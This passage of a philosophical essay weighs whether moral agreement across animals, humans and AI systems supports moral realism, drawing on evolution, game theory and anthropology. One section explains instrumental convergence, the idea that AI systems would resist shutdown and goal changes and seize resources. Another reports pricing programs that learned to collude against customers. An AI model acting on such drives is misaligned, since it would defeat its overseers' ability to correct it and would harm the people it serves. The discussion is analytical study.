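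Street's argument weakens the evidence from agreement between related species much more than the evidence from agreement between minds shaped by quite different pressures. If humans and chimpanzees share a moral leaning, the simple explanation in step 4 covers both. But suppose minds shaped by quite different pressures all came to hold the same moral belief, even though it did nothing to help some of them survive. Street's explanation would then fail for some of those minds, and it would be more plausible than before that they had detected a moral truth.

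### How much evolution explains

Philosophers on both sides have mostly taken it for granted that evolution shaped our moral beliefs. Levy and Levy question this in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. They think Street picked examples that suit her argument. Many people believe that racism is deplorable or that we shouldn't eat meat, and it's hard to see how either belief would help anyone leave more descendants. And hardly anyone believes it's fine to kill one's stepchildren, although that belief might well have helped.

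Street allows that culture and reflection can pull our judgements away from the tendencies evolution gave us. But Levy and Levy say that most scientists in the relevant fields think culture has had the larger influence on the content of moral norms. The norms also vary more than Street suggests. Nearly every society forbids incest, but societies disagree about which relatives the ban covers. All restrict violence in some way, yet some have allowed people to harm any outsider, and some have allowed them to harm women or disabled people within the group.

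Nor do the biological models that Street mentions lead straight to moral beliefs. She explains concern for one's family by kin selection, the process by which genes spread when they make animals help relatives that carry copies of them. According to Hamilton's rule, such helping evolves when

*rB* − *C* > 0

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, so a sacrifice that costs the helper one offspring pays only if it gives the sibling more than two. When the benefit is smaller, the same rule predicts conflict, even between parent and child. More importantly, the rule is about behaviour. It applies to ants, which presumably don't believe that they have duties to their sisters. Levy and Levy make the same complaint about models of reciprocal altruism, in which animals help those that have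 helped them.

Richard Joyce, another prominent debunker, thinks evolution gave us the capacity for moral judgement itself, because people who see cheating as forbidden are better at resisting the temptation to cheat. If so, we might expect people everywhere to draw roughly the same line between moral rules and mere conventions. Early studies of American children seemed to show this, but later studies found that people draw it in different places. In one, Brazilians condemned a man for having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, while Americans found the act disgusting but thought it only unconventional. Researchers who scanned people's brains also found no area that is active in all moral judgements and in nothing else.

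None of this shows that evolution had little influence on morality. The moral sense Joyce describes could have evolved from older parts of the mind while culture supplied its content. A weaker evolutionary explanation wouldn't automatically help realists either. If culture produced most of our moral agreement, we would again have to consider the causes that Hopster, Cofnas and Hassan describe. Some norms may also be what Levy and Levy, borrowing from Daniel Dennett, call a "good trick", an obvious solution to a common problem. People in hot countries cover their heads for this reason, and they may ban indiscriminate violence for the same reason.

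Levy and Levy's examples help Hasan in one respect. The belief that we shouldn't eat animals is among those that evolution explains worst, so agreement on it would be harder to attribute to shared ancestry than agreement that we should look after our children. The drawback is that most humans don't hold this belief.

### One ancestor or several

When two species behave alike, they may have inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, or each may have evolved it separately. In the second case, called convergent evolution, lineages separately evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Birds and bats both fly, for example, but their last common ancestor had no wings.

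How much evidence agreement between species provides depends heavily on whether they evolved their answers independently or inherited them. Suppose five species have the same built-in answer to the yes-or-no moral question from the earlier example. If they evolved it as independently as the five minds reached theirs, their agreement favours realism by the same factor of 5.2. If they all inherited it from one ancestor, they would have agreed whatever the answer was, so the factor is 1. It would still be 1 with a hundred more species descended from that ancestor.

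Yet separate evolution isn't enough to make agreement evidence for moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved their streamlined shapes separately, because water resists any animal that swims through it. We can learn from their resemblance which shapes move easily through water. Similarly, if many lineages separately evolved a tendency to help their companions, we'd learn that helping companions is often advantageous. An anti-realist can accept that, and if selection pressure alone explains the tendency, the Bayes factor is again 1.

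A realist might compare conscience with the eye, but the comparison would need a case in which a moral feeling helped an animal *because* it was correct. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both kinds of eye detect light. We can't explain why eyes are useful without mentioning light, since an eye helps an animal only by letting it detect where light is coming from. A feeling that one must feed one's children is useful as long as it gets the children fed, whether or not the feeling is correct.

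### Monkeys, apes and unequal pay

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which five female capuchin monkeys seemed to show a sense of fairness. Two monkeys sat next to each other and took turns trading a token for food. When both received cucumber, they usually kept trading. When one saw her partner receive a grape, which capuchins much prefer, she was more likely to refuse the trade or leave the cucumber uneaten, and some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

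Researchers call this inequity aversion, and over the next two decades they looked for it in many other species. The main difficulty is that a monkey might refuse cucumber simply because she has seen a grape and wants it. The original capuchins also refused more often when the grape went into an empty cage.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues tested the two explanations on a much larger scale in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024). They asked other researchers for the raw data from experiments in which an animal could accept or refuse food, and combined 23 studies with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table below gives the change in an animal's odds of refusing, and I have not put their conclusions into moral terms.

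| Comparison | Odds of refusing multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, against all other sessions | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | 1.0 | 0.99 |

The animals were more likely to refuse food when they could see better food, but whether a partner received the better food made no detectable difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no significant inequity aversion when they analyzed capuchins and chimpanzees separately. Their last comparison is compatible with a modest effect, since the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.4. They also left out other kinds of experiment, and results from other species could have hidden an effect in a single species.

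Bonobos may be such a species. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, combined their own results with those of an earlier experiment, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would complete a trade were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got something better. Both foods were in view throughout.

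Radovanović and colleagues then tested six bonobos with either a person or a machine handing out the food. In an earlier experiment with the same design, chimpanzees had refused food more often when a person handed it out, with or without a partner present, as if disappointed in the person. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave a partner the better food, which disappointment in a person can't explain. But they didn't refuse more often when a person favoured the partner, although they had in the team's first experiment. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation for this.

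Even a clear result would show only that bonobos mind getting less than others. Humans also sometimes object to getting more than others, and they object on behalf of third parties. If an ape turned down a grape because its partner had only a carrot, that would be much better evidence of a concern for fairness.

Capuchins seem to repay favours. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that experiments have consistently found them sharing food with those who shared with them, while results on inequity vary with small details of the set-up. If humans and monkeys inherited the habit of repaying favours from a common ancestor, the two cases count as one piece of evidence, and if they evolved it separately, the obvious explanation is that it was useful to both.

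### Why rats free trapped companions

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats will free a trapped companion. They put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate shut in a narrow container, and over repeated sessions the free rat learned to open the door. Many people took this as a sign of empathy, but critics suggested that the free rat only wanted company.

A later experiment from Bartal's laboratory, reported in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026), tested this suggestion by adding a transparent divider, so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate part of the arena. Over twelve daily sessions, five of eight rats regularly freed a cage-mate and four of eight regularly freed a stranger of another strain. None of the eight rats given an empty container learned to open it. In a second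 group of 56 rats, 31 came to open the container regularly.

The result for strangers is surprising, because rats seldom free strangers in the usual version of the test, where the two end up together. Ruzal and colleagues think rats may care about a stranger's distress without wanting its company. With only eight rats in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a real preference for cage-mates.

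Other experiments also suggest that distress is important to helping. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug opened a container to get chocolate but didn't free a trapped cage-mate. It also describes an experiment in which rats let a companion out of a pool of water but left the door shut when the pool was dry.

The evidence on the other side is less decisive. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats which had freed a companion many times kept opening the container when it was empty. That could be habit, since the rats in the 2026 experiment that had never found a companion inside never learned to open the door. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats that had already been taught to open the door still opened it sooner and more often when a cage-mate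 was inside than when the container was empty. The motive is limited, though, since rats in *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation* worked harder for sugar than to free a companion.

So wanting company probably isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't follow that rats want to help. A rat may find another rat's distress unpleasant and open the door to relieve its own discomfort. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, urges similar caution about mice that pull out the tongues of unconscious cage-mates, apparently to revive them.

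These experiments bear on Cofnas's suggestion that empathy explains our growing concern for animals. Ruzal and colleagues say that responses to others' distress evolved in species whose young need care, and that the brain mechanisms behind empathy are similar across species. If human empathy has the same origin, it began as a way of keeping offspring alive, and our concern for other creatures may be a side effect. A realist can correctly reply that empathy still gives us accurate information about suffering, whatever it evolved for, but anti-realists also accept that suffering exists. The realist needs to show that empathy also detects the objective badness of suffering, and nothing in the rat experiments suggests that it does.

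### Crows and octopuses

Rats, monkeys and humans are all mammals, so a shared ancestor may explain what they have in common. Crows' ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, tested 72 birds from eight species of the crow family. A bird could land on a perch that tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of the others. It got no food itself and had to stay on the perch while another bird came to eat.

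Only 12 birds landed on the perch significantly more often when they could feed the others than when there was no food or a net covered it. These birds delivered 98% of the food in one group of azure-winged magpies, which help to raise one another's young, and 64% in another. They delivered 21% among ravens, which don't breed cooperatively, and none among Siberian jays. Overall, birds from species that breed cooperatively landed on the perch more often, mainly because of the females. Among males, those from species that nest in colonies landed more often.

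An earlier study gave much the same test to 15 primate species, including human children. There too, the best predictor of giving was how much animals other than the mother looked after the young. Horn and colleagues also found that closely related birds weren't especially alike in their generosity, so common ancestry explains little of the pattern. This looks like convergent evolution, but the evidence for convergence is also evidence of the selection pressure that produced it. Biologists often recognise convergence by finding that unrelated species with the same trait live in the same way, and that way of life usually explains the trait without any need for moral facts.

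The birds' generosity may also depend on the test. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that the two species, both cooperative breeders, did not help their companions when helping meant passing them a token.

Octopuses are even more distant from us, since their ancestors and ours separated over 500 million years ago. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* describes octopuses that hunt with fish. Goatfish search for prey, while the octopus mostly decides where the group goes and tries to make the catch. The octopus also acts against partners that contribute less. Driving off a useless partner leaves more food for the octopus, so this may not be punishment for freeloading. If the behavior does have anything in common with human fairness, the benefits of cooperation would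 explain the similarity more easily than a moral truth that both species had noticed.

### Social dispositions without moral judgements

A rat that frees its companion may have no thoughts about right and wrong. *Animal empathy reconsidered* leaves open whether such a rat even feels full empathy, and a moral judgement requires more than empathy. Someone who judges that cruelty is wrong can apply that judgement to strangers, to people they dislike and to themselves.

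If animals have social dispositions but make no moral judgements, they can't agree with us about ethics. Animals would then drop off Hasan's list, leaving only humans and artificial minds. The animal experiments would still be relevant, but mostly to the shared-bias objection, because they indicate which feelings our ancestors had before anyone could argue about morality.

However, the experiments support that objection less strongly than it might seem. If Ritov and colleagues are right that most animals have no aversion to inequity, we can't simply have inherited our concern for fairness from monkeys, and it must have arisen later, through human evolution, culture or reasoning. Realists can think that reasoning played a part, but monkeys' lack of concern for fairness isn't evidence that it did.

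Hasan could also relax his requirement and count an animal's aversion as a primitive moral intuition. He would then have to accept inconvenient cases too. Worker bees kill their brothers, and male lions often kill the cubs of rivals. Anyone who treats a rat's helpfulness as a perception of moral truth but infanticide in lions as mere instinct is using human morality to decide which animals to count.

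A milder version of Darwin's thought experiment imagines that ravens and azure-winged magpies became as intelligent as people and began to argue about ethics. Darwin would expect the magpies to think it a duty to feed their neighbours and the ravens to think it optional. Sidgwick would expect the two species to agree in the end, and if they did, neither species' instincts would fully explain the agreement.

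## Cooperation as a strategy that suits almost any goal

Ravens and magpies that had learned to argue might come to agree about feeding their neighbours because a bird that shares its food is worth having nearby. Each species could learn this from its own dealings with others, without inheriting the view or copying it from the other species, and so could a human or a machine.

Greater variety among the minds barely weakens the explanation from cooperation, because that explanation depends on the situation the minds are in. Anyone has some reason to cooperate if they want something, their neighbours can help or hinder them, and they will meet those neighbours again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton set out the standard theory in 1981 and applied it even to bacteria, which can react to their neighbours without a brain.

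Minds with different ways of life would be more useful here than minds that are merely built differently. The blog post *Morality and evolution 2* (2014) mentions intelligent reptiles with hardly any social life, for whom cooperating might be a disadvantage. If such reptiles condemned cheating as firmly as we do, the benefits of cooperation wouldn't explain why.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

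Suppose two traders exchange goods in sealed bags. Each can cooperate by handing over a full bag or defect by handing over an empty one. The table shows one trader's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This trader defects | 5 | 1 |

If two traders trade only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two traders who both see this will defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma.

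Now suppose that after every exchange there is a probability *w* that the two will trade again. If both always cooperate, each can expect a total of

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

One way to protect this arrangement is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other trader defects and then defecting for ever. Someone who cheats a trader with this policy gets 5 points once and at most 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Honest trade is at least as good when

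3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

Tit for tat is a milder policy. A trader who follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other trader's previous move. Because this trader forgives, the other can also cheat in a new way, by alternating between defection and cooperation. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which totals 5 / (1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 / (1 − *w*²), which simplifies to 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither constant defection nor alternation beats steady cooperation against tit for tat, no other policy does.

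Here is what each policy earns on average against a trader who plays tit for tat:

| Probability of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

These conditions are not demanding. A probability of 2/3 means that the traders meet three times on average. They must also recognise each other and remember the last round. But they don't have to like each other or want the same things, because the points can stand for food, money, computing time or anything else a trader values.

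How stable this kind of cooperation is depends on how stability is defined. In a population where everyone plays tit for tat, a newcomer who cooperates unconditionally does just as well as the rest. Such newcomers can become common by chance, leaving defectors with easy victims. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, examine the conflicting claims that have resulted from different definitions. They find that a great many strategies are stable in a weaker sense, but that conditional cooperation like tit for tat can withstand the largest invasions.

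### Fair and unfair arrangements

Honest trade is only one of the patterns that repeated dealings can support. According to the folk theorem in game theory, if players care enough about future rounds, the threat of punishment can sustain any possible average payoffs that give each player more than they could secure alone. In this game, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting.

Suppose a lord alternates between cooperating and defecting while a peasant always cooperates. Over many rounds, the lord averages 4 points and the peasant 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 point a round. The peasant has good reason to resent this, but 1.5 is better than 1. As long as the probability of another round is at least about 0.85, the peasant does better by continuing to cooperate, and the lord has no reason to change. Permanent mutual defection is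 also stable.

So game theory predicts that lasting groups will often have *some* rules about returning favours and punishing cheats, but it doesn't predict a single morality. The lord and the peasant might even agree that a good peasant keeps his word. If very different minds all condemned cheating, the benefits of cooperation could explain it. Those benefits would explain less if the minds also all condemned the lord's arrangement, which is itself a way of cooperating.

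Differences in power reduce the incentive to cooperate. In the original game, each side gets 1 point a round after cooperation breaks down. Suppose one side is strong enough to get 2.8 instead. The threat of permanent retaliation then keeps it cooperating only if the probability of another round is at least 0.91. If it can get 3 points or more, no probability is high enough, because the stronger side loses nothing when cooperation ends.

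### Different goals, same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. He reasoned that a system is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off, leaves it without resources or gives it a different goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to adopt the same means.

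Cooperation can be a means to very different goals. Suppose one mind wants to map every asteroid and another wants to breed orchids. Both might sign contracts, honour them and refuse to deal with anyone who didn't. Each would be keeping its promises for the sake of a goal the other didn't share, but an observer could easily conclude that they had discovered the same moral truth about promises.

The same reasoning also predicts worse behaviour. Resources are useful for almost any goal, and taking them from someone weak can be easier than trading. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the asteroid-mapper a reason to deal honestly with its equals, but also to rob anyone who can't fight back.

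Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent mind could care only about orchids. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. It also doesn't refute moral realism, because Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and he allowed that a mind might have plenty of that skill but lack some further ability needed to recognise moral facts or be moved by them.

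Together the two ideas help show which kinds of agreement Hasan should look for. Instrumental convergence already explains why intelligent minds might agree about means, but not why they would come to value the same things for their own sake. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee this second kind of agreement. If it occurred, a realist like Parfit could suggest that the minds had all recognised the same moral truths, though common ancestry, common training and coincidence would also be possible explanations.

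### Programs that learned without human text

Researchers have put programs into situations like the prisoner's dilemma and let them learn from rewards alone. These programs have no biological ancestors and have never read anything, so studying them comes close to isolating the effect of the situation.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues reported one such experiment in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), in which two programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game whose payoffs make cooperation worthwhile. When each program treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, they learned to defect. They learned to play tit for tat only when each took account of how its own moves would affect what the other learned.

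Scarcity also affects cooperation. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues had two programs gather apples in a simple video game, where each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and attacked more often when they were scarce. Programs with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game, but more cooperative in another, where two wolves could earn more by catching their prey together. Greater ability helped the programs do whatever each game rewarded, rather than making them kinder in general.

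Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied programs that set prices for competing firms, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. For the firms, this is successful cooperation, with reciprocity, punishment and even a kind of forgiveness. Customers pay the higher prices and can respond only by buying less.

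Programs can also learn to enforce rules against harmless acts. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) had programs forage for berries, including one kind whose poison took effect only after a delay. The programs were better at learning to avoid the poisonous berry when eating it was taboo and others punished offenders. They did better still when eating a harmless berry was also taboo, apparently because the second taboo gave them more practice in enforcing rules. If several such groups all punished eating the harmless berry, their agreement would not show that eating it was wrong.

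None of these programs held moral views, as far as anyone can tell, and their designers chose what to reward. The experiments give limited support to the explanation from cooperation, because they show that reciprocity and punishment can arise without human text or a shared evolutionary past, though they do not always do so.

### Cooperative norms in human societies

If morality grows out of cooperation, people everywhere should approve of the behaviour that makes cooperation possible. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They used game theory and evolutionary biology to pick out seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that every culture would consider all seven morally good.

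The descriptions came from a digital archive of ethnographies, detailed studies of how a people live. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to cover every region of the world and to limit the number of societies that had borrowed from one another. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three readers discussed their differences until they agreed.

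They ended up with 962 moral evaluations, of which 961 were positive. The single exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. Approval was widespread for most of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Societies with recorded approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 47 |
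| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The low figures needn't mean that people disapproved. No society in the sample regarded any of the seven values as bad overall, and the researchers found more of them in societies that ethnographers had written more about.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values. It again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. A computer can get through far more text than three readers can, but a word count is a poor guide to whom people thought they owed loyalty or respect. Both studies also rely on the same archive, so any habits that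 ethnographers share could affect both. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that studies based on coded ethnographies suffer from non-random gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated ways of classifying beliefs.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it looks. The readers could count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, and English speakers tend to use such phrases for things they present as good. The readers also agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, scoring 0.58 overall and 0.14 for dividing resources on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Curry and colleagues do report, however, that no reader saw approval where another saw disapproval, though they sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all.

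The norms are also very general. The norm of returning injuries, for example, includes taking revenge. The instructions to the readers described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Societies varied in who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A society of slaveholders and a society of abolitionists can therefore both count as approving of property. Roughly as the folk theorem would lead one to expect, nearly every group has rules that sustain cooperation, but those rules can be good or bad for the people at the bottom.

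### How much of morality is cooperation?

The journal printed the study with comments from other scholars. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people moralise many things besides cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. People outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, he wrote, are hardly upset that the man is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly argues that the theory neglects disgust. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the example of selling kidneys, which many people condemn although buyer and seller would both gain.

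They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Both accepted that the division should be fair, but each favoured the version that paid them more.

Curry and colleagues answer nearly every objection. They expect norms to be self-serving, because the strategies behind them evolved to benefit whoever follows them. They treat marriage as teamwork and infidelity as breach of contract, and they propose that people may despise bestiality because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. Some of these explanations are plausible, but with enough ingenuity one could probably find a cooperative purpose for any taboo. Curry and colleagues also hold that people will condemn a cooperative act only when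 it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, and they explain the Chuuk thieves by a similar conflict between values. It is hard to say what observation would count against a theory this flexible.

The anti-realists' shared-bias objection requires only that cooperation explain the particular views on which different minds agree, not that all of morality be about cooperation. Cooperation explains views about keeping promises, returning favours and punishing thieves well, whatever explains sexual taboos.

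Another of Bloom's objections is harder to dismiss. Rats and dogs cooperate too, but presumably have no idea of right and wrong, so the benefits of cooperation can't fully explain why humans consider cheating *wrong* and not just annoying. Curry and colleagues reply that people who want to cooperate need standards that everyone can appeal to, whereas someone acting alone needs only private preferences. They add that moral judgements feel objective because cooperation is an "objective reality", in that some things promote it and others don't, whether we like it or not.

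### Moral truths as truths about cooperation

A realist can accept all of this and claim it as support. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that moral thinking evolved partly to track real facts about what makes cooperation last. Early humans needed others to choose them as partners, and the most reliable way to get a good reputation was usually to deserve it. As social life became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about work, property and family as it arose, so they came to rely on shared expectations and to resent anyone who broke them. These norms weren't arbitrary, because only some arrangements keep cooperation going.

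On this view, a moral truth is a rule that belongs to a near-optimal set of norms. A set of norms is near-optimal if living by it would bring a group large gains from cooperation, shared in a way that keeps the arrangement stable. Such truths are stance-independent because a whole group can be mistaken about which rules would work. Arvan's self-interest realism, by contrast, bases moral truth on what people want.

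If Sterelny and Fraser are right, explaining moral agreement by cooperation does not compete with explaining it by moral truth. Minds that agree because they have all learned what supports cooperation would be agreeing because of at least some of the moral facts. The shared bias raised as an objection would then be how these minds gain moral knowledge.

But they claim only a partial vindication of morality. They compare moral thinking to folk astronomy, which can guide people well even though much of it is false. They suggest that some norms only coordinate behaviour, as conventions about word meanings do, and that others may mark one group off from another. They also doubt that any single set of norms is best for everyone, since the best set depends on a group's size, diversity and way of life. So even if this kind of realism is true, we should expect minds that live very differently to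 disagree about a good deal.

Sterelny and Fraser also point out that evolution has made people endorse moral norms for their own sake, even in the occasional case where ignoring a norm would benefit them. So cooperation may explain even a sincere moral conviction that its holder would never give up for gain. Suppose we check whether the asteroid-mapper keeps its promises when nobody is watching and it will never meet its partner again. If it breaks them, it valued promises only as a means, but if it keeps them, cooperation may still explain why it values them.

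An anti-realist can accept the whole evolutionary story and deny that it is about moral truth. *Morality and evolution 2*, which discusses a draft of the paper, takes roughly this position. It compares a society where people look out only for themselves with one that values cooperation. The second will probably build better roads and do better science, but in the post's view this is a fact about survival, not a moral fact. Drawing a moral conclusion from it requires the further premise that survival or well-being is good. The philosopher Philip Kitcher reads the history differently. As Sterelny describes his position, morality is justified as an essential social technology rather than as a way of tracking facts, so it could work very well without being true.

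A more direct objection is that a practice doesn't become right just because cooperation requires it. Suppose two powerful clans can stay at peace only by jointly sacrificing a captive from a third, defenceless people every year. The peace is stable, and both clans gain enormously from it. Most of us would still say the sacrifice is wrong.

Sterelny and Fraser could answer that this arrangement isn't near-optimal, because a peace without sacrifices would be better. In practice that would almost always be true. But if no such peace were available, the answer would depend on their requirement that the gains from cooperation be "appropriately distributed". If "appropriately" means fairly, the definition of moral truth already contains a moral idea that facts about cooperation aren't enough to supply. If it means only that the distribution keeps the arrangement stable, the captives don't count,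 because they can't upset it. Sterelny and Fraser write that the gains are appropriately distributed "and hence stable", which suggests the second reading, though they might well resist the conclusion about the captives.

As with Railton's and Boyd's versions of realism, agreement between minds can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept the same facts.

### Beings that can't return a favour

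In 1751, David Hume imagined a similar case, in which we live among creatures that are rational but too weak to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. He thought the rules of justice depend on their usefulness to people who can help or harm one another.

The explanation from cooperation least predicts concern for creatures that can neither reward nor punish others, because traders have no reason to keep a bargain with them. Curry and colleagues accept some of these implications. In their theory, one way to resolve a dispute over resources is to divide them in proportion to bargaining power, which gives equal shares only to parties with equal power. They also predict that care in general, as opposed to care for relatives, friends or partners, is not a separate moral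 domain.

Cooperation can still give some protection to those who can't retaliate. Parents can retaliate on behalf of their babies, and a person who is kind to animals may gain a reputation for being trustworthy with people. Habits that evolved for dealing with partners may also extend to others, just as people can go on believing that promises matter after keeping them no longer brings any benefit. People can also treat an animal as though it were a partner. Smith and Kurzban offered the Indian ban on killing cows as a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that people may see the cow as a mother, a symbol of their group, or a creature that deserves gratitude for what it provides.

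The more revealing cases are those where concern requires sacrifice, nobody else will learn of it, and the beings who benefit have no protectors and nothing to offer, such as a hen at the end of her laying life. If many kinds of minds agreed that they owed her something, the benefits of cooperation would not easily explain their agreement, though empathy would remain an obvious explanation in humans.

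The evidence from humans gives moral realism only modest support. Most societies have eaten animals without much regret. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that adults tended to judge a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority figure had approved of it. We would expect this finding if moral judgement mainly serves people's dealings with those around them.

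The study of 60 societies left out some of the most relevant evidence. Its readers found much praise for generosity and condemnation of meanness, but they often had to exclude it because they couldn't tell whether the generosity was meant for relatives, friends or people in general. If much of it was meant for strangers who could give nothing back, the explanation from cooperation is weaker than the published figures suggest.

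Machines could in principle provide a clearer test. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. If similar programs stopped overcharging customers, even though nothing in their rewards encouraged it, the benefits of cooperation would not explain the change.

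## AI systems and the human text they learn from

Unlike the programs that learned to fix prices, language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude will give a moral opinion on almost any question, and models from competing companies often give the same one. Hasan considered artificial minds partly to avoid biases that living things might share. But a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. When several models condemn cruelty, they may only be repeating what people have said about it.

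The models are also less varied than Hasan's argument requires. Nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer, which dates from 2017.

### How far the models agree

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models from eight companies the same questions. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In one task, the models ranked five moral concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues think underlie people's moral intuitions. Five models gave the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. The other three each swapped one neighbouring pair, and all eight put purity last.

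Five concerns can be ranked in 120 different orders. If the eight models had ranked them at random, the chance that every ranking would match one particular order, or differ from it only by a swap of two adjacent concerns, is about 1 in 110 billion. The agreement was therefore not an accident, but shared bias could still explain it, because a common cause could easily produce a match this close.

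The models also answered several dilemmas, and the researchers pressed them for a decision when they hesitated:

| Dilemma | Answers from the eight models |
|---|---|
| Pull a lever so that a trolley kills one person instead of five | 7 would, 1 declined to choose |
| Push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five | 6 would not, 1 would, 1 declined |
| Steal an unaffordable drug to save one's wife | 8 thought the theft justified |
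| Leave one of nine people out of a lifeboat | 4 chose an artist, 3 a grandmother, 1 a sailor |
| Cooperate or defect in a single prisoner's dilemma | 7 defected, 1 declined |

The models agreed most when the details of the story favoured one answer. In the drug case, the druggist charges an extortionate price, the drug is certain to work, and the husband has tried everything else. The lifeboat story had no such details, and the models disagreed about it.

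In trolley problems, most language models would pull the lever but wouldn't push the person, although each act kills one and saves five. Humans typically answer the same way, perhaps partly because they recoil from pushing someone to their death. Language models have no body to produce that reaction, so Neuman and colleagues think they learned the distinction from how people write about force and intention. A realist could reply that pushing really is worse, and that humans and models are both right. But the models recognised these famous dilemmas and recited the philosophy about them, so their answers may have been closer to summaries of an old debate than to fresh judgements.

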